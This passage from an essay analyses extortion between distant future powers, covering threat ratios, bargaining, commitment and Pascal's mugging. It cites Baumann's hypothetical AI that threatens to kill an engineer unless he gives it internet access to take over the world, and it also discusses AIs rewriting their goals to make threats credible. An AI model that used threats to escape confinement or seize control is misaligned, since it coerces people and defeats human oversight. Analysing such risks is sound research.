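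The formula assumes that harm grows in proportion to $r$ until it reaches the limit. This seems to fit how most people think about misery. According to DiGiovanni, commonly held views imply that adding a miserable life to a miserable population is just as bad however large that population already is, whereas adding happy lives brings diminishing returns. A rich target with such a view cares less and less about extra happiness at home, but cares as much about each extra farm abroad as about the first. For some other agents, each new farm might matter less than the last, so a threatener would have to spend more and more to achieve the same effect.

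It also matters how cheaply a threatener can make bad states compared with good ones. Forethought lists this as an empirical possibility that would make bad things outweigh good things even for somebody who considers happiness and suffering equally important. Suppose that a unit of resources can produce $k$ times as much bad as good, and that a share $s$ of all resources goes into executed threats while the rest produces good things. The total value is then

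$$(1-s) - ks$$

To bring the total down to zero, executed threats would have to take up half of all resources if $k$ is 1, but only one percent if $k$ is 99. We don't know what $k$ would be for an advanced civilization, or whether it would be greater than 1.

An agent's moral views alone can put it in much the same position. DiGiovanni describes views that give some forms of suffering *lexical priority*, meaning that preventing them comes before any amount of other goods. A target with these views would give up everything it had at home to prevent one such farm, unless giving in would lead to more suffering elsewhere.

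### Honor, revenge and other reasons to care about abroad

Most of the exposed agents so far have been kind, but an agent can be exposed without being kind. Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that many value systems share an interest in preventing s-risks. A threatener can also use values outside the perimeter that have nothing to do with suffering.

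The most familiar example is the welfare of family members. A father who is indifferent to strangers may still give up a great deal to protect a daughter who lives abroad. A threatener who can harm her has as much power over him as it would have over someone who cares about everyone equally.

Some people want others to suffer. DiGiovanni reports a common intuition that people who violate basic moral rules deserve to suffer more than is needed to reform them or deter others. Suppose a war criminal has escaped from a vengeful power and now lives in its neighbor's territory. The neighbor could threaten to give him a palace and a pension. Carrying out the threat would lower $v$ without hurting anyone in any ordinary sense.

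Honor and religion can be exposed in similar ways. A neighbor could put up a statue mocking the power's founder or desecrate a shrine on its own side of the border. Forethought imagines two people, Annie and Bob, who both think worship is important but disagree about which deity to worship. If Annie minded what Bob's people worshipped, Bob could threaten to build more temples. He might have wanted to build some of them anyway, which would make it hard to separate extortion from trade.

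Some people value undisturbed nature for its own sake. A neighbor could threaten to clear the wildlife from a distant planet. If the target instead worried about wild animal suffering, the neighbor could threaten to fill an empty planet with wild animals.

### Reaching an agent that cares only about itself

A purely local agent has no outside values, so according to the two-term model nobody can extort it without breaching its perimeter. An odd exception, which the reading-group summary of Bostrom's book also mentions, is that an AI might simulate creatures to make others outside uncertain about which creature they are.

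Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* describes how such a threat might work. Dr. Evil sits in an impregnable battlestation on the moon and plans to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force can't reach him, so it creates an exact duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation and sends both the same message. If the duplicate behaves as if he were surrendering, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never lies, and he doesn't care about duplicates at all.

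But he can't tell whether he is Dr. Evil or the duplicate, because both remember growing up as Dr. Evil and both are reading the same message. Elga argues that he should consider each possibility equally likely and therefore surrender, assuming his plans aren't worth the risk of torture.

Elga supports the equal split with a story about a man called Al. Researchers duplicate Al overnight and toss a coin that has a 10 percent chance of landing heads. In one version, they wake only Al if it lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Elga argues that the person who wakes has learned nothing about the coin, so he should still give heads a 10 percent chance. In another version, both wake whatever happens. Let $q$ be how confident Al should then be that he is Al. If somebody told him that either the coin had landed heads and he was Al, or it had landed tails and he was the duplicate,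 he would know exactly what the person in the first version knows. His confidence in heads should therefore be 10 percent again:

$$\frac{0.1q}{0.1q + 0.9(1-q)} = 0.1$$

The only solution is $q = \tfrac{1}{2}$.

The same principle lets the Force strengthen its threat by making more copies. Suppose that it makes $n$ duplicates, that torture would be a loss of $T$ to whoever suffered it, and that the real Dr. Evil would lose $G$ by giving up his plans. His chance of being a duplicate is $n/(n+1)$, so he should surrender if

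$$nT > G$$

With a thousand duplicates, even fairly mild torture might be enough.

In *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) rejects Elga's principle, arguing that such principles usually rest on confusing risk with uncertainty and lead to incoherent views in some paradoxical cases. He also finds problems with Elga's concept of evidence. If he is right, Dr. Evil need not assign the two possibilities exactly equal probability. But he could safely ignore the message only if he were very confident that he was the original, and it is hard to see what could justify that confidence once he knows about the duplicate.

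Secrecy may be Dr. Evil's best protection. The Force has to know enough about his mind and surroundings to reproduce his experiences at every moment, and Elga assumes that it does. If Dr. Evil kept that information from leaving the battlestation, the Force couldn't make a convincing duplicate.

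## When such a threat pays and what it costs

An agent may care about many things outside its perimeter and still never be threatened, because a threatener must expect to gain from the threat. That gain depends on the size of the demand, what the threatener would lose by doing the harm, and how likely the target is to give in.

### Demand, reply, execution

The neighbor with the farms moves first, by making its demand or leaving the first power alone. The first power then pays or refuses. After a refusal, the neighbor either builds the farms or drops the matter. Clifton gives payoffs for a shorter version of this game, in which the threatener commits itself when it makes the threat, so harm always follows a refusal. The target's payoff comes first in each pair:

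| | Threat | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| Target gives in | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Target refuses | −10, −2 | 0, 0 |

If the target gives in, it transfers 5 units to the threatener and nothing is destroyed. If it refuses, it loses 10 units and the threatener loses 2, for a total loss of 12.

If the threatener thinks the target will give in with probability $p$, it gains on average when

$$5p - 2(1-p) > 0$$

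which means that $p$ must exceed 2/7, or about 29 percent. So a threatener can profit even if most targets refuse. Suppose that it makes ten of these threats and three succeed. It collects 15 units and spends 14 on carrying out the other seven threats, which leaves a profit of 1. Its targets lose 85.

The game has two stable outcomes, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Either the threatener makes the threat and the target gives in, or the target is set on refusing and the threatener, knowing this, makes no threat. Clifton points out that the two sides may fail to settle on the same outcome. The threatener may expect the target to give in when the target had planned to deter threats by refusing, and then the harm occurs.

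The target has a threshold too, if it isn't sure that the commitment is real. Let $q$ be the chance that the threatener would go through with the threat. Refusing then costs the target $10q$ on average and paying costs it 5, so it should pay if $q$ is above one half. For a demand $D$ and a harm $H$, the condition is

$$q > \frac{D}{H}$$

If the harm were 1,000 instead of 10, a half-percent chance would be enough. A threat of enormous harm therefore needs very little credibility, at least against a target that acts on small probabilities.

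### Baumann's three ratios

In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, s-risk researcher Tobias Baumann looks for rules of thumb about when extortion is feasible. In his example, Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and $500 of her own, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000.

Baumann's $r_1$ is what the threatener stands to gain divided by what it stands to lose. Alice could gain $1,000 or lose $500, so $r_1$ is 2. His $r_2$ is what the target would lose by giving in divided by how much more it would lose by refusing. Bob would lose $1,000 by paying and $9,000 more if Alice pressed the button, so $r_2$ is about 0.11. Baumann's "threat ratio" $t$ is the harm to the target divided by the cost to the threatener, which here is $10,000 over $500, or 20.

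He expects extortion to work well only if $r_1 > 1$, $r_2 < 1$ and $t > 1$, and he shows how each condition could fail. If pressing the button cost Alice $5,000, $r_1$ would drop to 0.2 and the attempt would be much less plausible. If she demanded $9,000, $r_2$ would be 9 and Bob would have little to gain by paying. If the button destroyed all of Alice's money along with Bob's, $t$ would be 1 and Bob would have trouble believing her.

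Clifton's game shows what $r_1$ measures. A committed threatener gains on average if

$$p > \frac{1}{1 + r_1}$$

In that game $r_1$ is 5/2, which gives 2/7 again. Alice needs the probability that Bob pays to be more than one third, or more than five sixths if the button cost her $5,000. When $r_1$ is 1, she needs even odds. Even odds are not a special threshold, however, and a threatener nearly certain of payment could go ahead with a much lower $r_1$. Baumann calls these conditions heuristic.

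The harm-to-cost ratio $t$ is harder to interpret than $r_1$ and $r_2$. We can calculate $r_1$ from Alice's preferences alone and $r_2$ from Bob's alone, but $t$ divides Bob's loss by Alice's, so it is meaningful only if we measure both losses in the same unit. For the button, we can use dollars. For the farms, we can compare the resources the first power would give up to prevent them with the resources the neighbor would spend on them.

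With a common unit, the condition on $t$ is often unnecessary. If a payment is worth as much to the threatener as it costs the target, $r_1 > 1$ requires a demand larger than the cost of the threat, and $r_2 < 1$ requires a demand smaller than half the harm. Both can hold only if the harm is more than twice the cost of the threat, which puts $t$ above 2. When Baumann sets $t$ to 1 by making the button destroy everything Alice owns, $r_1$ falls to 0.1, which would be enough by itself to make the threat unattractive.

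Baumann leaves open how a threatener would choose the size of its threat. A larger threat makes refusal more frightening, which lowers $r_2$, but the threatener would also lose more by carrying it out, which lowers $r_1$. If the harm and the threatener's loss grow in proportion, $t$ stays the same.

### Counterthreats

In a companion essay, *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann gives Bob a button as well. It destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat would now cost Alice $2,500 and Bob $11,000. (Since he has only $10,000, the last $1,000 would have to be debt.) The harm-to-cost ratio falls from 20 to 4.4, and $r_1$ falls from 2 to 0.4. To expect a profit, Alice must now put the chance that Bob pays above five in seven, rather than above one in three.

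Bob's own incentives hardly change. Refusing is now slightly worse for him, so $r_2$ moves from 0.11 to 0.10, a little in Alice's favor. He also has to be willing to spend $1,000 to punish her after he has lost everything else. If Alice thinks he will do so with probability $m$, her expected cost is $500 + 2{,}000m$ dollars, and $r_1$ drops below 1 once $m$ exceeds one quarter. A counterthreat can therefore have some effect even if the person it is aimed at thinks it probably won't be carried out. Baumann thinks people find it easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion.

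Some of Baumann's other ways of lowering the ratios work poorly for outside values. He suggests holding wealth that a threatener can't use. If Bob had a doctorate instead of money, and Alice had a button that would erase it, she could hurt him but he would have nothing to give her. But a power that controls a galaxy has energy and matter, which a threatener could use for almost any purpose. Baumann also suggests hiding what one cares about, so that threateners can't find the most effective threat. This would be difficult for a power that openly campaigns against factory farming. (Baumann writes that hiding would lower $r_2$, but by his definition a less effective threat raises it.)

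Shared values offer more protection. Suppose the neighbor cares a tenth as much about the animals as the first power does. Farms that do 100 units of harm to the first power then do 10 to the neighbor, which also spends 10 on building them. Its total cost is 20, so the harm-to-cost ratio is 5 instead of 10. The ratio would stay below 10 however cheap building became, because the neighbor's own distress would grow along with the farms.

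### What defenses do to the ratios

For comparison with an ordinary attack, suppose the first power has a city worth 100 units that the neighbor could destroy for 10 if it were undefended. The harm-to-cost ratio is 10. If the first power builds defenses that raise the cost of the attack to 10,000, the ratio drops to 0.01 and the threat is useless. A complex of farms that does 100 units of harm and costs 10 to build also has a ratio of 10, but the defenses don't change it because the neighbor builds on its own land.

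If the neighbor builds defenses too, the farms can become a better threat than before. Suppose that without those defenses, the first power could answer the farms with a raid in which the neighbor loses 40 units and the first power loses 10. In total, the neighbor would lose 50 units and the first power 110, or 2.2 times as much. Once the neighbor's defenses stop the raid, that ratio returns to 10.

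A power can punish a threatener without crossing a border by refusing to trade with it. Baumann observes that making a threat can end the threatener's chances of future trade with its target, so a valuable trading partner has some protection. If each side would lose 30 units from ending trade, the threatener's loss from carrying out the threat rises to 40 units. For a demand of 20 units, $r_1$ falls from 2 to 0.5. But this helps only if the neighbor needs the trade, and a power with its own galaxy may not need much from anyone.

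### What the target would pay

These ratios help to show whether a threat is attractive, but they don't determine a price. For farms that do 100 units of harm, the payment depends mostly on which promises and threats the two sides can make binding:

| Assumption | Payment if the farms cost 10 | Payment if they cost 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can commit | 0 | 0 |
| Both sides can commit and they bargain as equals | 45 | 25 |
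| Only the threatener can commit, and it makes one final demand | up to 100 | up to 100 |

If nobody can commit, the first power can ignore the demand, because after a refusal the neighbor would gain nothing by spending 10 units on the farms. Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, reach the same conclusion in a more general model, where a threat that is costly to carry out can't extract any money.

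They also consider a threatener that would enjoy carrying out its threat. A single payment is useless, because the threatener would take the money and do the harm anyway. But in a game with no fixed end, the victim can pay in installments, and the threatener holds back because it expects the next one. This is closer to trade than to extortion, since the threatener would otherwise have done the harm. It suggests that the first power should pay its neighbor a little at a time for its restraint rather than all at once.

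Shavell and Spier assume that the threatener can carry out its threat only once. In *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, Schwarz and Sonin (2004) show that this assumption matters a great deal, because a threatener that cannot commit can still extract a stream of payments if it can divide the harm into small pieces or take steps that only risk causing it.

Their example is the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who had secret letters about Louis XV's plans to invade Britain. He threatened to publish them unless the king gave him money and let him stay in England. Publication would have disgraced d'Eon in both countries, so the court didn't take the threat seriously. He then published a pamphlet with a few fragments and vague hints, and France gave him an allowance and let him stay.

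Farms are easy to divide in this way. After a refusal, the neighbor could destroy a tenth of them for 1 unit, which would be worthwhile if it expected the first power to start paying again. In the equilibrium that Schwarz and Sonin describe, the victim pays because it expects to be punished for every missed payment, and the threatener punishes because one unpunished refusal would end the payments for good. But both sides must already have these expectations, and the same model has other equilibria, including some in which they occasionally go to war.

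The argument also fails if everyone knows where the harm must stop. If there is room for exactly ten farms, the neighbor has no reason to build the tenth after a refusal, because it would have nothing left to threaten. Since no one would pay to prevent the tenth, the neighbor has no reason to build the ninth after a refusal either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first.

The figure of 45 comes from a theory of bargaining by the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier work on bargaining to situations in which the parties can make threats. Each side first commits to what it will do if they fail to agree, and then they bargain with those threats in the background. Suppose also that utility is transferable, so that a payment of one unit costs the payer exactly what it gives the recipient. Without an agreement, the neighbor loses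 10 and the first power loses 100. An agreement saves them 110 between them, and each gets half of the saving. The neighbor ends up at $-10 + 55 = 45$ and the first power at $-100 + 55 = -45$, which means a payment of 45. For a harm $H$ and a cost $c$, the payment is

$$\frac{H - c}{2}$$

The even split depends on treating the two sides symmetrically. Nash (1950), in an earlier RAND paper of the same title, said one could derive his solution either from general properties a settlement should have or from a model of how the players negotiate. Neither derivation requires the settlement to be morally fair. The first power gives up 45 units to avoid something the neighbor had no independent wish to do.

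The formula gives the neighbor a positive payment exactly when the harm exceeds the cost, which corresponds to Baumann's condition that $t$ be above 1. But the size of the payment depends on the difference between harm and cost, so counterthreats look much weaker than their effect on the ratio suggests. Alice could get $4,750 from Bob before he had his button and still get $4,250 afterward, although the harm-to-cost ratio had fallen by more than three quarters. A counterthreat to end trade, at a cost of 30 to each side, would leave the payment for the farms at 45. In Nash's theory, a counterthreat helps the target only to the extent that it hurts the threatener more than the target.

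The formula also gives the neighbor no reason to be moderate. If the neighbor could do twice the harm at twice the cost, it would get twice the payment, and it would never have to build anything because the two sides always agree. A neighbor that feared a refusal would be more careful.

The neighbor can get the highest payment if it alone can commit. It makes one demand and binds itself to ignore any counteroffer and to build the farms if the first power refuses. If it demands 99, the first power must choose between losing 99 and losing 100, so it pays. The cost of the farms doesn't affect the price, because the neighbor never expects to bear it. This works only if the first power believes the threat completely, has 99 units to give, and trusts the neighbor to leave the land empty once paid. The first power must also not have committed itself beforehand. If it had already bound itself to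 refuse, and the neighbor knew this, the neighbor would get nothing.

### Why some threats are carried out

If both sides knew all the payoffs and each other's commitments, they would always avoid the farms. Threats go wrong when one side misjudges the other.

Suppose that the neighbor can commit but doesn't know how much the first power minds the farms. It considers every figure between 0 and 100 equally likely. If it demands $D$, the first power will pay only if the farms would be worse than that, which has a probability of $1 - D/100$. After a refusal, the neighbor has to spend 10 on building. Its expected gain is

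$$D\left(1 - \frac{D}{100}\right) - 10 \cdot \frac{D}{100}$$

which is highest at a demand of 45. (The match with Nash's figure is a coincidence that comes from making all the values equally likely.) The neighbor then expects the first power to refuse 45 percent of the time. It expects to gain about 20 units on average, while the first power expects to lose about 35. Nobody in this example is irrational or cruel, yet the neighbor builds the farms in almost half of all cases. They are the cases in which the first power minds least, which limits the damage somewhat.

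The first power would therefore like to appear indifferent, and the neighbor would like to appear fond of farming. Economists have studied this problem in other settings. *Threats and Promises* (Eaton and Engers, 1994) compares ways of influencing someone whose costs and benefits are uncertain. It finds that such attempts can encourage the action they were meant to discourage, because the other party has a reason to mislead. If a power pays its neighbors not to farm, several of them may start farming to convince it that they enjoy it.

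Giving in can also lead to losses beyond the original demand because, as Baumann notes, it encourages others to make threats. Suppose that each payment of 45 brings another demand of the same size with probability $f$, and that a single refusal would end the demands. The expected total is $45/(1-f)$, which exceeds 100 once $f$ is above 55 percent. Beyond that point, letting the farms be built is the smaller loss. Carrying out a threat makes the neighbor's later threats more believable, but it also makes other powers less willing to cooperate with it. Baumann guesses, without much confidence, that such effects usually hurt the threatener on balance.

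Several powers may care about the same animals. Baumann asks whether Alice would find it easier to extort ten people who would lose $1,000 each than to extort Bob alone, and concludes that it depends on how well the ten can coordinate. When the threat is against outside values, the harm isn't divided among the powers that hold them. If ten powers all hate factory farms, one complex that costs 10 units can do 100 units of harm to each of them, and the harm-to-cost ratio rises to 100. Collecting the money would be awkward, though, because each power would prefer the others to pay, and one that did pay might still see the farms built because another had refused.

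Several agents may also threaten the same target. Baumann describes a "threat auction", in which they outbid one another with ever larger threats. The target can't satisfy all of them, so some of the threatened harm is likely to occur. He tentatively expects such auctions to work badly for the threateners, because a target facing many demands has more reason to refuse them all.

### How much of the future's value threats could destroy

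Forethought considers what all this could mean for the long-term future. The essay asks how likely we are to reach a "mostly-great" future, one that achieves most of the value it could have had, if groups with different moral views trade with one another and a small but meaningful fraction of all resources goes into executed threats. The answer depends on which moral view is correct:

| Is there a limit on how good things can get? | How bad things count | What Forethought expects |
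|---|---|---|
| Yes | Together with good things, and not very heavily | A mostly-great future is likely |
| Yes | Together with good things, but heavily | A mostly-great future is unlikely |
| Yes | Separately, with a limit at least as large | A net value of zero at most |
| Yes | Separately, with no limit or a much larger one | Probably a future with negative value |
| No | Not heavily | Uncertain |
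| No | Heavily | A mostly-great future is unlikely |

The net value can be zero even if only a small share of resources goes into harm. Suppose that good things can add at most 100 to the value of the world, bad things can subtract at most 100, and 1,000 units of resources are enough to reach either limit. In a universe with a million units, executed threats that use 1 percent of the total use 10,000 units, ten times what they need to subtract the full 100. The other 99 percent can add at most 100, which only cancels the harm.

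Supporters of views with no upper limit on value also can't be satisfied with a modest share of resources, because every additional galaxy matters to them as much as the last. Trade helps if the same resources can serve two views at once. For example, if one group wants people to be very happy and another wants them to be very wise, they could create people who are both. Forethought considers this kind of overlap unlikely for views with no upper limit. Even without harmful threats, it would expect trade to fall short of a mostly-great future on those views, but to do much better on the rest.

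The weak point is the assumption that executed threats use a meaningful share of resources. Forethought doesn't estimate that share, and the threat game is consistent with a share of zero. Let $T$ be the share of all resources that threateners have committed to doing harm if targets refuse, and let $f$ now be the fraction of those threats that targets refuse. Executed threats then use a share $s = fT$ of all resources. They cancel all the good in the world when $s$ reaches $1/(1+k)$, where $k$ is again how many times as much bad as good a unit of resources can do. If $k$ is 99, this happens when threats are backed by a tenth of all resources and targets refuse one in ten of them. If $k$ is 1, the same refusals would reduce the world's value by only 2 percent.

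Small probabilities can matter as well. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that nobody ever carries out a threat, and a 10 percent chance that executed threats take up 5 percent of all resources. If a future without executed threats is worth 1 and $k$ is 99, the bad case is worth −4. The expected value of the future is then 0.5, half of what it would be without the risk. Forethought concludes that we should try hard to prevent executed threats even if that requires large sacrifices, since most of the moral views it considers are sensitive to them. This seems reasonable if $k$ could be large.

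Targets could keep $s$ at zero by always giving in, but the resources they hand over would go to people who use them for something else. Forethought suggests that people with the correct moral view may be less willing than others to make threats. Such people would give up resources without ever gaining any through threats, and could lose most of what they have even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

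Suppose that a group like this controls 10 percent of all resources, and that a threatener demands a tenth of the group's share and threatens to spend 0.1 percent of all resources on harm if it refuses. With a $k$ of 99, that harm would roughly cancel out all the good the group could do with everything it owns. Giving in would lose it only a tenth of that good, so it gives in. The next threatener can use the same argument to demand a tenth of what remains, and the group then has even less to weigh against the harm. After giving in seven times, it has less than half of its original resources, and after 22 times it has less than a tenth.

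## How a distant or unobservable threat becomes believable

If the neighbor can still change its mind after a refusal, it gains nothing by building the farms, and the first power can ignore its demand. The neighbor can foresee this, so it has no reason to make the demand.

Game theorists call a set of plans *subgame perfect* if no player could gain by departing from its plan at any stage of the game, including stages that nobody expects to reach. Clifton points out that a plan to carry out a threat after a refusal fails this test if doing so would hurt the threatener, so such threats between rational agents who meet only once are not credible unless something changes the last move. Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), give three ways to change it. A threatener can reduce its own freedom of action, alter its future payoffs so that backing down hurts, or manipulate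 the risk that the situation will escalate out of control. Slantchev also rejects the common claim that a credible threat must hurt the target more than the threatener. Whether the neighbor would carry out its threat depends on whether it prefers building to backing down, not on the first power's feelings about animals.

A threat is hardest to make believable when the harm would come long after the dispute. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann imagines an AI that needs internet access to take over the world. It threatens to kill an engineer if he refuses to connect it and it later takes over some other way. Once it had taken over, it would no longer need the threat, and Baumann thinks it is unclear whether the AI could commit in advance to carrying it out.

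### Ways to bind a threatener

Reputation can make a threat credible if the threatener expects to make more of them. Suppose that other targets will pay if the neighbor builds the farms after a refusal, and that nobody will pay if it backs down. Building costs $c$, each later payment is worth $D$, and the neighbor values a payment one round from now at a fraction $\delta$ of a payment today. Building is then worthwhile if

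$$\frac{\delta D}{1-\delta} > c \quad\text{or, equivalently,}\quad \delta > \frac{c}{c+D}$$

With Clifton's payoffs, $\delta$ must exceed 2/7. A round takes at least as long as a message and its reply, which is 5 million years between Andromeda and the Milky Way. The neighbor would therefore have to discount the future by less than about one part in four million per year, including any allowance for the chance that it stops existing. If the two powers were ten light years apart, it could discount by up to about 6 percent a year. A threatener could also build its reputation on closer victims, as long as the distant ones eventually saw what it had done.

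A threatener can also carry out part of the threat, as the Chevalier d'Eon did with his pamphlet. Baumann notes that this fails when the harm can happen only in the distant future. It is also slow between galaxies, because the first power would not see the farms until 2.5 million years after the neighbor built them.

Some threateners may not need a commitment device, because anger would make them carry out the threat. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other can accept the split or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. People often reject unfair offers even though it costs them money, and Clifton treats this as equivalent to carrying out a threat. But AI systems don't have the signs of anger that humans evolved, so others might not recognize an AI that would take revenge.

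Delegation works better at a distance than most ways of making a threat believable. *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) suggests that AIs might commit themselves by deploying subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. The neighbor could send a fleet to an empty galaxy with orders to build farms there unless the fleet receives news that the first power has paid. If the ships could not receive any other order, the neighbor could not back down. However, the first power would have to believe that the ships existed and had no hidden receiver, and news of a payment would have to reach the ships in time.

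An AI might instead rewrite its own goals so that it wanted to build the farms after a refusal. Others could verify this if they could read its source code. Clifton describes *program games*, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced them in 2004 using the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. He considered a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and betrays its opponent otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither can gain by switching, since any other program would be betrayed. A threatener could similarly submit a program that builds farms unless the other program pays.

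Reading a program is not enough to make a threat believable, though, because the program may not control what happens. In one of Clifton's examples, two robots make their moves by pressing buttons, and a robot might press a different button from the one its code chose. Clifton calls such mismatches "credibility gaps" and suggests that cryptographic proofs about physical objects might help close them. The gap is very wide between defended powers, because anyone can transmit code, but the computers that supposedly run it are behind the threatener's defenses. Inspectors would have to go inside, where they might learn which habitats hold the farms. If they did, the threatener would lose some of the secrecy that protects the farms from the target's lasers.

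The effect of a small amount of doubt is less clear. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in observing the first player's move eliminates the advantage of moving first. If the second player is already sure what the first has done, it will dismiss any surprising signal as an error, so the first player can't influence it by doing something else. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, a reply, shows that this result depends on ruling out randomized strategies. If players can randomize, there is always an equilibrium that keeps nearly all of the advantage when the noise is small. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment with four versions of a game like Bagwell's, each with a signal of different quality, in which experienced players did not behave as he predicted. A little noise therefore probably doesn't stop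 a threatener from being believed, but these results don't cover a binding deep inside a secretive power, which outsiders can't inspect at all.

### From the demand to the payment

A committed threatener still gets nothing unless the target learns of the demand, believes it, can pay, and trusts that paying will end the matter. If each of these conditions has an independent 70 percent chance of being met, and the harm follows when any of them fails, the threatener gets paid 24 percent of the time. That is less than the 29 percent it needs with Clifton's payoffs.

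The demand will be out of date when it arrives because, like a laser fired from Andromeda, it will rely on information that is by then 5 million years old. The target may since have stopped caring about animals or spent the resources.

A target might also decide not to listen. Baumann treats it as an open question whether a threatener can force a message on a target that doesn't want it. The first power would find it hard to stop watching the sky, because it needs its telescopes to detect attacks, and a threatener could encode its demand in anything those telescopes would detect. The first power could use a filter that reported projectiles and deleted demands, but the filter would have to recognize demands without revealing their content, and it might also delete honest offers of trade.

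Even a perfect filter helps only if the threatener knows about it before committing. A neighbor that knows its demand will go unread has no reason to spend anything on farms. But if it has already committed, the first power loses 10 units in Clifton's game, with no chance to lose only 5. Between galaxies, news of the filter takes 2.5 million years to arrive, and a neighbor that commits before then will carry out its threat even though the first power never read it.

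*The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) offers some support for not looking at what a threatener has done. In many standard games, if the second player has to pay even a small cost to observe the first player's move, the outcome is the same as if the move were invisible. A second player who is confident about what the first will do won't pay to check, so the first player gains nothing by committing. But the paper's applications include models of competing firms, and it is uncertain how far the result extends to a target that could suffer enormous harm by guessing wrong.

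Suppose the demand does get through. Baumann points out that every threatener wants to look determined and every target wants to look stubborn, whatever they plan to do. Each should therefore respond only to signals that a bluffer would struggle to produce. A bluffer could easily send a radio message describing an unstoppable fleet. The first power could measure the neighbor's waste heat to estimate how many farms it could build, but this wouldn't show whether it would build them.

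### What can cross a defended border

If the first power wants to transfer resources to the neighbor, it has to send matter or energy. Matter is a poor choice over long distances, because sending it at 90 percent of the speed of light takes as much energy per kilogram as launching one of Millidge's projectiles. Sending it at a tenth of the speed of light takes about 1/250 as much energy, but the trip from the Milky Way to Andromeda then takes 25 million years. The neighbor would also see a heavy object heading toward it at high speed and might reasonably deflect it. Sending energy as a beam is faster, but the same equipment could be used as a weapon, so the neighbor would have to tell the first power where to aim and trust it not to do damage.

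The first power could instead give up territory, either by promising not to settle an empty galaxy or by withdrawing from one it already holds. Nothing has to cross the border, and the neighbor can see whether settlers arrive or leave. This may be the most practical form of compensation between distant powers, at least while unclaimed galaxies remain. It is also very hard to reverse once the neighbor has settled and defended the galaxy.

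A threatening neighbor might care more about policy than resources. It could demand that the first power adopt a religion, stop campaigning against farms, or use a tenth of its own galaxy to make something the neighbor likes. The first power can do all of this at home, so complying is easy, but its defenses also keep the neighbor from checking that it has complied. Baumann notes that threats become less attractive if a target can pretend to give in while secretly sabotaging what the threatener wants. A power that nobody can invade could keep pretending for a very long time, unless it let inspectors in.

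Information is the easiest thing to hand over, since it travels at the speed of light and the sender keeps a copy. A young civilization might badly want a rival's designs. But civilizations with nothing left to invent, like the ones in Millidge's war, would have few useful secrets to offer, and the first power would be foolish to reveal the locations of its habitats.

The first power must also expect the payment to end the matter. If building farms would leave the neighbor worse off, it has no reason to build them after being paid, but it has a strong reason to demand another payment. Paying in installments, as Schwarz and Sonin describe, would give the neighbor a reason to keep behaving well. In their model, such an agreement can hold even when the payments shift the balance of power, though it may not if the parties are risk averse.

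Distance weakens this arrangement further. Suppose the first power beams energy to a neighbor in Andromeda, and the neighbor secretly starts building the farms anyway. The first power sees them 2.5 million years later and cuts off the beam, but energy already on its way keeps arriving for another 2.5 million years. The neighbor therefore receives energy for 5 million years after breaking the agreement. If the two were ten light years apart, it would receive energy for only 20 years.

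### Harm that nobody can check

All of this assumes that the first power could eventually see the farms. Suppose instead that the neighbor claims to have a sealed computer and threatens to fill it with suffering minds. Making this claim takes no resources. If one power in a thousand would run the simulation, and the rest would lie about it whenever lying helped them, all thousand would send the same message. The target therefore learns nothing from the message and should still put the chance that the neighbor would run the simulation at one in a thousand.

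If a neighbor threatens to cause suffering inside a computer that nobody else can see into, it gains no reputation by carrying out the threat. A bluff would frighten the target just as much and use fewer resources. The only powers that would go ahead may be those that enjoy causing suffering and those bound by commitments that outsiders can't see. Even after giving in, the target can't check that the suffering has stopped. The threatener could avoid these problems by letting inspectors examine its computer, but then the harm would be verifiable.

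However, discounting the claim may not be enough, because a threat of enormous harm needs very little credibility to work, and the neighbor can claim more harm. If the target gives in, other powers have a reason to make similar claims of even greater harm.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turns this problem into a story about Blaise Pascal. A mugger in a dark alley threatens to shoot Pascal but has forgotten his gun, so he makes an offer instead. Pascal has 10 livres in his wallet, worth one happy day to him. The mugger says that he has magical powers and will use them tomorrow to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in exchange for the wallet. Pascal thinks the chance of this is one in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is

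$$\frac{10^{18}}{10^{16}} - 1 = 99$$

happy days, and Pascal hands over his wallet.

Bostrom's mugger succeeds with a promise, but the mugger in the original version threatens minds that the victim can't see. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$ people. One arrow means raising to a power, and each additional arrow means repeating the previous operation. $3\uparrow\uparrow 3$ is about 7.6 trillion, and $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$ is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high. The number in the threat, with four arrows, is vastly larger still.

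Yudkowsky worried about an AI that followed a formal version of Occam's razor, in which a hypothesis is less likely the longer the computer program needed to describe it. Adding an arrow makes the program only slightly longer but the number of victims vastly larger, so the stakes grow much faster than the probability shrinks. An AI that simply did this calculation might pay the stranger, even though most people would laugh at the threat.

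One reader objected that refusing to pay could just as well save the people, so the possibilities should cancel out. Another answered that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance, and with stakes this large, even a tiny difference is enough to favor paying. A third argued that a stranger who could do such harm would exaggerate it anyway and ask for more money, so the number carries no information. This is a good reason to ignore the exact figure, but it doesn't reduce the probability of some enormous harm to zero.

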